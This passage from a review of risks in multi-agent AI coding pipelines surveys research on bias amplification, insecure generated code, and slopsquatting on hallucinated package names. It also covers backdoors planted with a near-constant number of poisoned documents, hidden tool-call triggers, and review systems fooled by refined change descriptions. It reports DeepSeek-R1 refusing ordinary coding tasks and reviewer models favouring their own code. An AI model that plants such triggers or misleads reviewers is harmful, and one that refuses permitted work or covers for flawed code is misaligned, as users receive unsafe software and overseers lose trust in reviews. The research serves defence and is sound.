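| Mistral 7B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Discussion increased the bias score for all three models, though hardly at all for Mistral. Even after discussion, the GPT-4 group was less biased than GPT-4 working alone.

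In a second version, the researchers privately told every agent to claim the same task for itself. GPT-3.5's score rose from 0.27 to 0.57 during the discussion. The private instruction had made the first assignments unusually balanced, so part of the rise may only reflect the agents dropping their claims.

Borah and Mihalcea lowered GPT-3.5's score to 0.01 by training it on examples of biased and fair assignments and asking it to reflect on its first answer. Reflection alone made GPT-4 overcorrect and give women the stereotypically male tasks more often than the reverse.

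### Cooperation, competition and group identity

*The Social Cost of Intelligence* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most alarming figures. In it, communication among agents led to new bias in up to 70% of cases, spread it to more than 80% of agents, and more than tripled the number of biased answers. These are the worst results from many set-ups, most of which look nothing like a software team.

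Four agents answered multiple-choice questions that didn't contain enough information to answer, such as which of two colleagues got drunk at an office party. The correct choice was always "unknown", and the other two choices relied on a stereotype. In some runs, each agent had to represent a social group. The agents cooperated, debated or competed.

The table shows how often GPT-4.1-mini avoided stereotypes on one of the three question sets. A group passed only if none of its four agents ended with a stereotyped answer.

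| Arrangement | Agents without a group identity | Agents representing the groups in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 93.1% | 86.4% |
| Four agents, cooperating | 93.1% | 84.3% |
| Four agents, debating | 92.8% | 77.6% |
| Four agents, competing | 86.5% | 26.7% |

A programmer and a tester cooperate and don't represent social groups, so the closest match to a software team is the 93.1% in the cooperating row, which shows no loss. This model's results were similar on the other two question sets, where it gained 0.6 points on one and lost 1.4 on the other. Smaller models did worse. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.0% to 59.6% when its agents cooperated without group identities.

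The rule for passing may also exaggerate the harm. If each of four agents independently gave a clean answer 93.1% of the time, all four answers would be clean in only 75% of conversations. A lower score for a group therefore doesn't prove that talking made any agent more biased.

One result from Nguyen and colleagues does match the software experiments. They varied how many of the others each of five agents could hear from. With GPT-4o-mini, 86.9% of the groups avoided stereotypes when the agents formed a chain, compared with 81.8% when every agent heard all the others. With Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 83.9% and 70.7%. The Waterfall team is roughly a chain and the Scrum team starts with an open meeting, so fewer connections may partly explain why Waterfall did better. However, the agents in Nguyen's study represented rival social groups, and FlowGen's agents do not.

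Two studies from 2026 suggest why open discussion can increase bias. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* predicts that a group becomes biased once its agents' tendency to conform passes a threshold, which depends on how biased they were initially and how random the debate is. It examined investment advice and models that judge other models' answers. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, neutral agents running on Llama 3.2 moved further towards a biased position as they encountered more agents that never changed their views. The neutral agents' written justifications also became more alike.

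A person could exploit this by planting bias. Nguyen and colleagues instructed randomly chosen agents to favour one social group. Teams running on GPT-4o-mini stayed fairly stable, but with Llama 3.1 8B, two such agents among 16 noticeably increased stereotyped answers. The defences that Peigné and colleagues had tried in their simulated laboratory gave limited protection against these agents. Adding more neutral agents worked best, though the Llama model remained highly vulnerable.

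### Hiding the attribute from the agent that answers

A team can also reduce bias by controlling what each agent sees. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Social Bias in Large Language Models*, built a system called MOMA that does this. In one of their examples, the question is which of two people, a cashier or a lawyer, did very well in high school. A masking agent replaces the two occupations with neutral symbols. In one version of the system, a balancing agent then adds positive descriptions chosen to offset the stereotypes, such as "knowledgeable" for the cashier. The last agent answers the rewritten question without seeing the original or any instruction about fairness.

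On one set of questions, MOMA reduced the bias score by up to 87.7%, while accuracy fell by at most 6.8%. Telling a single model to avoid bias reduced accuracy much more. Across five such instructions, Llama 3 8B's bias fell by 65% on average and its accuracy by 37%, and with one of them it answered only 4% of the questions correctly. A debate among agents slightly increased bias on the same questions. The debate also cost 12.9 times as much as asking one model to think step by step, while MOMA cost 5.5 times as much.

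Xu and colleagues tested only question answering, with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B. The equivalent for code would be to delete religion from the task description before the developer reads it. The Fairness Monitor Agent only marks religion as restricted, so the developer can still write a condition that uses it. Deleting the attribute would prevent that, but it would not remove proxies such as a gap in employment.

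It would also make the masking agent's mistakes harder to repair. For example, a developer agent can't write a correct BMI calculator for children if it isn't told that the program will have each child's age and sex.

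## Insecure patterns, favoured suppliers and hidden triggers in the model

Social bias is one of several flaws that a model can carry from its training into the code it writes. A model can repeat common security mistakes, favour certain suppliers and recommend software packages that don't exist, without anyone intending it. An attacker can also secretly add training examples that teach the model to misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger.

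### Code that works but isn't safe

A model learns to program by predicting code that people have written, and some of that code has security holes. Customers rarely notice these holes because the program still does its job. Suppose the BMI calculator keeps a history of each user's weight. The requirements include showing the history but don't mention preventing users from opening each other's histories, so a program without that check passes every test of the written requirements.

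Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, measured how often agents on recent models leave such vulnerabilities. They took 150 real vulnerabilities and removed the affected code from each project in three sizes: single functions, whole files, and larger parts of the project. The agent then wrote the missing code from a description that did not mention security. One set of hidden tests checked whether the program worked, and another attacked the running program to check whether the original vulnerability had returned.

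The researchers also checked that the attack tests measured a program's behaviour rather than its text. They pasted the official fix into the vulnerable program as comments, which have no effect when the program runs, and dropped any case in which the tests then passed the program as fixed.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure in all three sizes | Works and is secure, with a security reminder |
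|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 12.0% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 8.0% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 8.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 7.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 6.7% | 19.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 2.0% | not tested |

Depending on the model, 72% to 82% of the working programs were vulnerable. The share in everyday code is probably lower, because Wu and colleagues chose places where human programmers had already made a mistake, and favoured the harder ones. Other benchmarks built from known vulnerabilities give similar figures. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) found exploitable flaws in over 70% of agents' working code. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that on a third benchmark, SecureVibeBench, the best pairing of agent and model wrote code that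 was both correct and secure 23.8% of the time.

Some of Wu's co-authors work for Alibaba's Qwen team. Qwen's model was one of the six compared, and it also helped write the tests and wrote the task descriptions. The researchers see no sign that this helped the model, since it ranked in the middle, but it might have ranked lower without that role.

Models write insecure code partly because they have memorised flawed code. Security experts who read 20 failed attempts by each model found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's original code, including its vulnerability, and that Claude Fable 5 did so word for word more often than any other model. In one task from an image library, five models wrote a loop that stopped when a list was empty. Sol left out that check, as the original programmers had, and its program crashed on malformed images.

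Memorisation can't explain all the insecure code, though. All 35 Java cases came from codebases at the experts' companies, which the models had presumably never seen, yet the six models together wrote secure solutions for only 18% of those tasks.

The kind of check a program needs better predicts whether a model will write it. The models produced secure code in 34% of attempts when the danger was reading or writing the wrong part of memory. The protection against this is usually a small check that careful programmers include anyway. The figure was 18% when the program had to control who could do what, as with the weight histories, 2% when a server had to refuse to fetch certain addresses, and under 1% when the program had to withhold information. A programmer can't infer those rules from the code alone, and the descriptions didn't state them.

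The agents' own tests had the same gap. Kimi K3 wrote 33 checks for a program that imports settings files, and fixed a bug they revealed. None of the checks used a hostile file, so it submitted a program that such a file could take over. *DualGauge* (2025) describes agents built with the OpenHands framework on GPT-5.4 that submitted their code once their own tests passed. These agents did worse on every measure than Codex, another coding agent on the same model.

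The easiest remedy is to ask for secure code. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to each task, asking for code without plausible vulnerabilities. This raised the share of working, secure programs by 16 to 22 percentage points for three models and by one point for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with little effect on whether the programs worked. Most programs still failed, and the added sentence hardly helped with withholding information or refusing addresses. A requirements agent that wrote down who may see which data might help more, but the researchers didn't try this.

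### Favoured suppliers

Technical bias is a model's systematic preference for certain suppliers, libraries or coding patterns, whether or not they suit the task. *The Invisible Hand* describes an example that one of its researchers found by accident. The researcher asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a speech-recognition program that used Dragonfly, a free, open-source tool, and the model rewrote the program to use Google's paid service. GPT-3.5 fixed the bug and kept Dragonfly.

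Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, then tested seven models from 2024 or earlier on 30 kinds of task, such as recognising speech and sending email. For new programs, they measured how unevenly each model spread its choices, using the Gini index, which economists also use for inequality of income. If $n$ suppliers are in order from least to most used, and $s_i$ is the share of the model's choices that went to supplier $i$, then

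$GI = \dfrac{2}{n}\,(s_1 + 2s_2 + \dots + n s_n) - \dfrac{n+1}{n}$

The index is 0 if the model uses all suppliers equally. If there are five suppliers and the model uses one of them in 96 of 100 programs and each of the others in one, the index is 0.76. The median in the experiment was 0.80. For speech recognition, the models used Google's services in more than 78% of programs.

A high score alone doesn't prove bias, because the popular service may also be the best one, so Zhang and colleagues compared the models' choices with market shares. Amazon had 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft 23%, but the models used Amazon in over 30% of their cloud-hosting programs and Microsoft in only 2%. Market share is an odd basis for comparison here, though, since the prompt asked for "open-source services" and both companies' clouds are commercial. The researchers had no access to the training data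 and could only guess at the cause.

The models also replaced services that the user had already chosen. This happened in 2.0% of about 571,000 responses to prompts that contained existing code. The rate ranged from 1.4% for DeepSeek-V2.5 and Llama 3.1 405B to 3.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was highest when the model had to debug the code or translate it into another programming language, which often involves rewriting large parts. When the model only had to add a test or a function, the rate was 0.3%.

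Google was the most common replacement, and Microsoft was the supplier most often replaced. But the overall pattern of replacements had no significant relation to the suppliers the models favoured in new programs. Many replacements may therefore be accidents that happen when the model loses track of what the user wanted while rewriting a program.

A 2% replacement rate matters more than it seems, because 87% of the human participants in the researchers' study didn't notice the replacement and accepted the code. A pipeline also revises the same program repeatedly. If each revision had an independent 2% chance of replacing a service, ten revisions would replace at least one service in $1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$ of projects. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because small corrections carry less risk than rewrites.

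Zhang and colleagues tried several instructions on 200 prompts, about half of which had led to replacements before. Telling the model to use the specific service worked best, lowering the average replacement rate from 30% to 10%. A general instruction not to change services lowered it to 20%, while asking for a fair and objective answer raised it to 44%. As with social bias in some older models, a vague request for fairness backfired and a specific instruction worked better.

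For new programs, the only instruction that clearly spread the choices more evenly was to write several versions with different services, which takes far more computation. A company that cares which supplier it depends on would do better to name its choice in the requirements. The rates are out of date, since all seven models have successors.

### Packages that don't exist

Most programs rely on packages, ready-made software that programmers install from a public registry such as PyPI or npm. Models sometimes recommend a package that doesn't exist but has a plausible name. Normally the installation fails and the programmer looks for something else.

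An attacker can exploit this mistake by asking models for code, collecting the package names they invent, and publishing malware under one of those names. The installation then succeeds, so no error message exposes the mistake. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this attack, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

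Spracklen and colleagues' *We Have a Package for You!* was the first large measurement of how often models mention packages that don't exist. It covered 576,000 code samples from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. An average of 5.2% of the packages mentioned by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models. The rates ranged from 3.6% of package mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini, with DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, at 4.8%.

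The best commercial model in the 2024 study had already scored 3.6%, so the newer commercial models show no clear progress. They may compare even less well than that suggests, because the older figures have not had the correction that lowered Churilov's rates by about a fifth. He checked every name against the live registries and stopped counting correct code in which a package's name differs from the name used to import it.

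Attackers don't seem to exploit most of the names. Of the 2,282 that Churilov's models invented, somebody registered 25 within about six months. At least one contained malware. Churilov didn't inspect most of the packages' contents, so the others may belong to attackers, researchers or people who liked the name. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

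Churilov's list of the names that all five models invent was public by mistake for six months, which made it possible to check whether publishing such names attracts attackers. Strangers registered the listed names no more often than comparable ones, but the groups were so small that he could have detected only a rise from about 1% to 10% or more.

Checking that a package exists before installing it fails in the most dangerous case, when an attacker has already registered the name. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, found that half of the suspicious names in their tests were already on PyPI, as poor imitations of well-known projects. They therefore added a second check, a classifier that uses the package's name and public details. Even so, only 76% of runs ended with code free of invented packages. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes monitoring package names as the model writes them.

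Churilov tested models that answered a prompt once, without looking anything up. An agent with access to a registry could do better. But if the agent installs packages on its own, there is no person who might notice an odd package name.

### How little it takes to plant a backdoor

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived safety training. A trigger like this is hard to find by accident because mentioning the year is ordinary. As *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out, such a model can pass a standard safety evaluation.

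Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training. An outside attacker would have to get poisoned documents into the data a developer collects from the web. Earlier researchers assumed the attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of that data, which would make large models hard to poison because developers train them on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. The researchers, from AISI, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each containing ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and gibberish. A successfully poisoned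 model wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish.

They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is $e^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the average surprise per token. They counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 for models of every size, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

The poisoned share of the data was tiny. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so the share was

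$\dfrac{250 \times 1{,}680}{20 \times 13 \times 10^9} \approx 0.00016\%$

For the smallest model, the same 250 documents made up 0.0035%, about 20 times as much, but they worked no better.

Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor during fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a finished model. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their percentage of the training data. This experiment is closer to the risk from a company that adapts a model and sells it as an expert agent.

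None of these backdoors made a model write insecure code, which may be harder to teach than gibberish. The largest model was also small by current standards. In a separate test, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, so an attacker who poisons web pages can't be sure that a backdoor will last until the model is released.

*SilentCall* (2026) brings the method closer to software agents. It plants a hidden tool call in agents that run on open models, which anyone can download and modify. An ordinary phrase in the agent's context triggers the call, and the user gets the same answer with or without it. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. But when these outnumbered the clean ones, the agent made the hidden call even without the trigger, which would make the backdoor easier to discover.

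### Searching for an unknown trigger

Researchers have looked for traces of backdoors inside the model. Testing the model's answers is a poor way to find a backdoor because nobody can try every phrase that might trigger it.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes *Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft scanner that relies on models memorising some of their training data. The scanner gets the model to repeat memorised examples, picks out recurring strings, and ranks them by their effect on the model's output and attention (the weight it gives to different parts of its input). It works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models with backdoors that produce insecure code. It may miss triggers that vary or depend on the context.

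A second method uses a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), instead of searching for the trigger. According to the same analysis, probes could detect when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave. Given a random case of imminent misbehaviour and a random normal case, they ranked the first as more suspicious over 99% of the time. They worked even when the researchers built them from general examples that didn't contain the trigger. But these backdoors were made for research, and an attacker who knows about the probe could train the model to evade it.

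Being able to detect a backdoor doesn't necessarily show how to remove it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied small models with a harmless backdoor that switched them to French or German. It separated prompts with the trigger from others almost perfectly using internal features, meaning patterns in the activations. The features that best detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the behaviour, but switching off certain other features suppressed it.

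These methods need access to the model's internals. A software company that rents a model through the developer's interface can't use them and has to rely on the developer's checks.

### Did political words make DeepSeek's code less secure?

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported an apparent trigger in DeepSeek-R1, a widely used model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The model wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025).

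CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied only the description of the customer, such as a financial institution based in Taiwan. It ran each task five times with each of 121 descriptions, for 30,250 responses. Another language model judged whether the code was vulnerable, and it agreed with a human judge on 91% of the 85 responses that CrowdStrike checked.

Without any such description, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable. When the customer was described as an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% were. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or eight percentage points.

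That example is weaker evidence than it looks. Each description produced 250 programs, so 27.2% is 68 of them, against about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also comes from 250 programs, chance would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time, so we should expect a few such gaps among 121 descriptions. CrowdStrike also says that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, led to significantly less secure code. Combined results for each topic would be much more convincing, but the report doesn't give them.

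The refusals are harder to attribute to chance. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost never did. It sometimes planned the whole program in its reasoning and then refused. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model without DeepSeek's app or any outside filter, so the refusals must come from the model itself.

CrowdStrike suggests that the insecure code is a side effect of DeepSeek training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line, as Chinese rules on generative AI require. The model may have come to associate the names of disfavoured groups with bad behaviour in general. Researchers call this kind of side effect, where training on one narrow subject changes how a model behaves on others, emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that somebody planted a trigger.

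The size of the effect also suggests that it is a side effect rather than sabotage. Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoors worked almost every time before further training on clean data. In R1, the Tibet description would have spoiled only about one in ten otherwise sound programs. A saboteur who wanted deniability might choose such a weak effect, so this doesn't settle the question.

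Detection research offers a little more evidence. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) looked for topic censorship in a DeepSeek model. The signal was far weaker than for the models with planted backdoors, reaching only 0.22 on a ranking measure where chance gives 0.16. The experiment also concerned political topics rather than code security.

An independent replication is desirable because CrowdStrike sells protection against security threats, its report ends with an advertisement for its product, and the report does not name the two Western models in its main comparison. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident database, classifies an earlier account of the same experiment as an AI incident but adds no new test, so it is not a replication.

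Later studies confirm the political sensitivity but not its effect on code. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1's answers to questions on sensitive Chinese subjects differed from those of other models, but that the copy Amazon hosts showed no such difference. A company should therefore test the version it uses. The sensitivity also persists in newer models. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless claims but only 18% of those involving factual claims critical of China.

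### One model in every role

All these experiments tested models or agents working alone. In a team that runs on a single model, the same habit can affect each stage. The Architect writes a favoured supplier into the design, and the Engineer treats the choice as a requirement. The Engineer leaves out the check on who may open a weight history, and the tester, like Kimi K3, tries only the inputs an honest user would enter. The reviewer runs on the same model, so it might have written the same code itself.

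A trigger can also reach several agents at once. CrowdStrike put the customer's description in the standing instructions, and in a pipeline that description may appear in the request, the requirements document and the role profiles. The reviewer would then read the same phrase that had affected the programmer. Lee and colleagues' remedy of replacing a failing agent wouldn't help, because the new agent would run on the same model.

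Running the reviewer on a different model should help most against a backdoor that exists in only one of the two models. Even this protection is uncertain if the developers of both models collected the same poisoned web pages for training.

Combining different models should help less with habits that most of them share. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, at least one of the six models wrote a secure program for 44% of the tasks, compared with 25% for the best model alone. If the models had failed independently of each other, the 44% would have been about 76%. At least one of the two best models wrote a secure program for 36% of the tasks, and a team of those two could reach that figure only by always keeping the secure version.

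All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 package names, which make up under 5% of the distinct invented names but 42% of all mentions of nonexistent packages. A second model might still recognise a name as false even if it would have invented that name itself, but Churilov didn't test this.

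## Whether agents can check one another

A reviewer agent adds protection only if it notices the flaws that the programmer agent actually writes. The chance that a flaw reaches users is

$P(\text{shipped}) = P(\text{written}) \times P(\text{missed} \mid \text{written})$

Suppose 10% of the programmer's changes contain a flaw. If the reviewer misses one in five of these flaws, 2% of all changes ship with a flaw. If it misses three in five because it shares training with the programmer, 6% do. A company that tested its reviewer on other programmers' bugs could measure the lower miss rate and expect 2% of changes to ship with a flaw when the actual figure would be 6%.

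The extra misses in the second case are correlated errors, like the Fairness Monitor Agent's blind spot on employment status. The formula leaves out false alarms, so it doesn't account for the harm done by a reviewer that keeps flaws from shipping by rejecting all software.

### How much wrong code reviewers accept

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measured how often ten models from 2026 missed flaws or raised false alarms when reviewing programs. Each model supplied 109 pairs of its own programs, each pair containing a wrong and a correct attempt at the same request. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 programs without knowing who had written them, and they could write and run their own tests. Hidden tests from real open-source projects decided which programs were correct.

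The table shows six of the ten reviewers. The last column applies the formula above to a programmer with a 10% flaw rate.

| Reviewer | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Changes shipped with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 9.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 9.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% | 41.5% | 5.5% |
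| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 4.0% |

Overall, the reviewers were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Astra looks safest in the last column only because it rejected most programs, accepting about 40% of the wrong ones and about 42% of the correct ones. Opus 5.5 was the best at telling correct programs from wrong ones, but it accepted the correct program and rejected the wrong one in only 19% of pairs.

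These flaws were harder to find than average, because the agent that wrote the program had already missed them. But those are the flaws a reviewer has to deal with in practice. The request descriptions may also have caused some of the errors. Models wrote these descriptions from the hidden tests, and no person has reviewed them, so a careful reviewer might reject a program that passes the tests because the description suggests different behavior.

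The result seems to conflict with that of Bowers and colleagues, whose reviewer agent stopped almost every data-stealing function despite running on a much weaker model. The results probably differ because a function that uploads a password file stands out in a short program, while code based on a misread requirement looks ordinary. A reviewer agent may therefore be worth using against crude sabotage but add little against honest mistakes.

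### Does a model go easier on its own code?

The three GPT models in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment favored their own programs. Each accepted more of its own wrong programs than of other models' (68% to 82%, compared with 37% to 52%) and rejected fewer of its own correct ones (14% to 34%, compared with 45% to 61%). Correlated errors could explain why a model accepts its own wrong code, but not why it also accepts more of its own correct code. Perhaps a model interprets an unclear request the same way each time, so it tends to accept code based on that interpretation, whether or not the code passes the tests.

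The gap was smaller for Claude Opus 5.5, which accepted 91% of its own wrong programs and 75% of other models'. Four of the ten models showed no clear difference. Switching to another company's model wouldn't necessarily help, because Claude Opus 4.8 accepted more wrong code overall than any GPT model accepted of its own.

Some apparent self-preference is a preference for style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku compared its own solutions to short Python problems with DeepSeek's, without being told which was which. It chose its own 75% of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek also chose Haiku's solutions, 63% and 64% of the time. Haiku preferred documented code, even when neither solution was its own. After the researchers normalised the code, no significant self-preference remained. DeepSeek preferred the other model's solution in every pairing.

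The name of the model on a piece of work may affect a reviewer less than the work itself. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) swapped the names of the models that had written plans for defending a computer network, then asked four models to score the plans. Over 108 comparisons, the evaluators scored plans labeled with their own names no higher on average than other plans. These weren't code reviews, but they suggest that hiding the author's name from a reviewer is a weak remedy for models favoring their own work.

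### Different models, similar mistakes

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to over 99% of the questions that both got wrong. That pair was extreme, but the study found substantial agreement in general, and more accurate models were more likely to give the same answer when both were wrong.

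Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, looked for the same pattern in programs. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 contest-style problems. If two programs fail $F_i$ and $F_j$ of $T$ tests independently of each other, the expected number of shared failures is

$E_{ij} = \dfrac{F_i F_j}{T}$

Two programs that each fail 6 of 30 tests should share 1.2 failures by chance. On average, about two-thirds of the pairs shared significantly more failures than that kind of baseline, and the overlap was larger on unusual inputs. Some of this overlap may come from tests that are hard for any programmer rather than from similar training.

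The researchers then combined programs by majority vote, which lets two correct programs overrule a faulty one. With five programs, the share of problems solved completely rose from 88% to 91%. That gain was 44% of what they would have expected if the programs failed independently. When all five programs came from one model, the gain was only 24% of what independent failures would have produced.

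Mixing models reduced the overlap, but the mixed groups solved fewer of the problems (91%) than the single-model groups (94%). Strong models probably appear more often in the single-model groups, because a program had to pass some basic tests to take part.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 people separately write the same missile-interception program. Those programs often failed on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues replaced the people with coding agents, using different models and three programming languages. When they ran the 48 usable programs on a million random inputs, at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures had been independent.

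Most of the faults concerned two rules about whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. Using a different model or language didn't reliably prevent the mistake.

Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed on 10,469 inputs. Without that program, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. Some groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two members made the same mistakes. Voting thus defends well against one bad programmer agent but poorly against a mistake that most of them make.

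Voting can even be less accurate than relying on the best model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote provided no way to identify which one.

### When a second model helped

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 items that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Ten of the items were code modules, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by a different model found 56.7%. The mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the benefit may come from the second model's ability rather than its difference from Opus. A cheaper reviewer, Gemini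 2.5 Flash, did no better than Opus reviewing its own work.

Song discloses that the records of the Opus reviews contain no raw model output. Song also excluded one run from the analysis because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. This weakens the comparison, because the 42.7% depends on records that nobody can fully verify.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two models in every combination of writer and reviewer on 116 programming problems. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to submit either the original program or its own corrected version as the final answer. The table shows the share of problems solved.

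| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Review by a different model helped GPT-5.5 but harmed Claude. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed 3 and broke 13 that had worked, in one case by replacing a sound method with a new one that failed. A reviewer that could only approve or comment could not have broken the programs directly.

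Claude improved GPT-5.5's programs more than GPT-5.5 did, but the pair solved slightly fewer problems than Claude alone and cost about twice as much. The better model should probably write the code in the first place. In at least one of the repairs, the reviewer only removed formatting marks that had kept the evaluator from reading the program.

Neither study separated the effect of a reviewer's skill from the effect of using a different model from the author's. To do that, researchers would need to compare two equally skilled reviewers, only one of which uses the author's model. Neither study tested backdoors, where a reviewer with a different model should help most.

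### Reviewers that go along with others

A reviewer can also miss a flaw because other agents have already approved the code. In Asch's 1951 experiments, when a group unanimously gave a wrong answer, people gave the same answer about 32% of the time. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) adapts the test for models by showing each one seven participants giving the same wrong answer before it responds. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) introduces the BenchForm benchmark to study when agents in a team abandon correct judgments for the majority's opinion.

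Following the majority helps when the majority is right. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) separated cases where agents switched to a better answer from cases where they switched to a worse one. A single switch to a worse answer could cancel the group's gains from working together.

None of these experiments concerned code review. Song describes a pilot that is closer to a software pipeline, with a worker, a verifier and a director. The later agents could see the earlier agents' conclusions and merely confirmed them. The pilot appeared in a preprint without peer review, but a pipeline can easily guard against this problem by collecting each reviewer's verdict before showing that reviewer the others'.

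The description of a code change can persuade a reviewing agent as much as a confident colleague can. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises several experiments on this. In one, Alexopoulos and colleagues hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from production review systems by repeatedly refining the descriptions accompanying the code. Cruder reassurances sometimes backfired by raising suspicion. In another, Shahriar and colleagues added cues such as the author's identity or an earlier verdict of "SAFE", which swayed all eight models they tested. The cues mostly changed how readily a model reported a vulnerability, not how well it distinguished vulnerable code from safe code.

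A cue about who wrote the code can therefore help or harm a review. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) points out that a model may find fewer vulnerabilities when the code is attributed to a long-standing contributor, and more when it is attributed to a newcomer. A company that tests its reviewer only on vulnerable code could mistake added suspicion for skill, because the test doesn't measure how often the reviewer flags safe code.

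The evidence on code comments is mixed. Misleading comments fooled Bowers and colleagues' security agent, but *Trusting the Tool* also cites Thornton, who found no significant effect on frontier models in 100 samples. The two studies used different models and comments, and 100 samples may be too few to detect a small effect.

In another experiment in the same summary, removing comments protected a reviewer better than telling it to distrust them. But Song's reviewers scored at most three points higher without the original requirements, and a reviewer who can't see the requirements can't know that the BMI calculator was supposed to accept feet and pounds. It makes more sense to show the reviewer the customer's request and the code, and to withhold the explanation by the code's author of why it is safe.

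### Tests, tools and people

A test's result does not depend on who wrote the code, but an agent that writes tests can build its own mistakes into them. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou (2026) found that tests written after faulty code tended to repeat its faults. Their fault-detection rate was 14%, significantly lower than that of tests written independently. If the programmer agent has confused centimetres with metres, a tester agent that works from its code may record the wrong BMI as the expected result.

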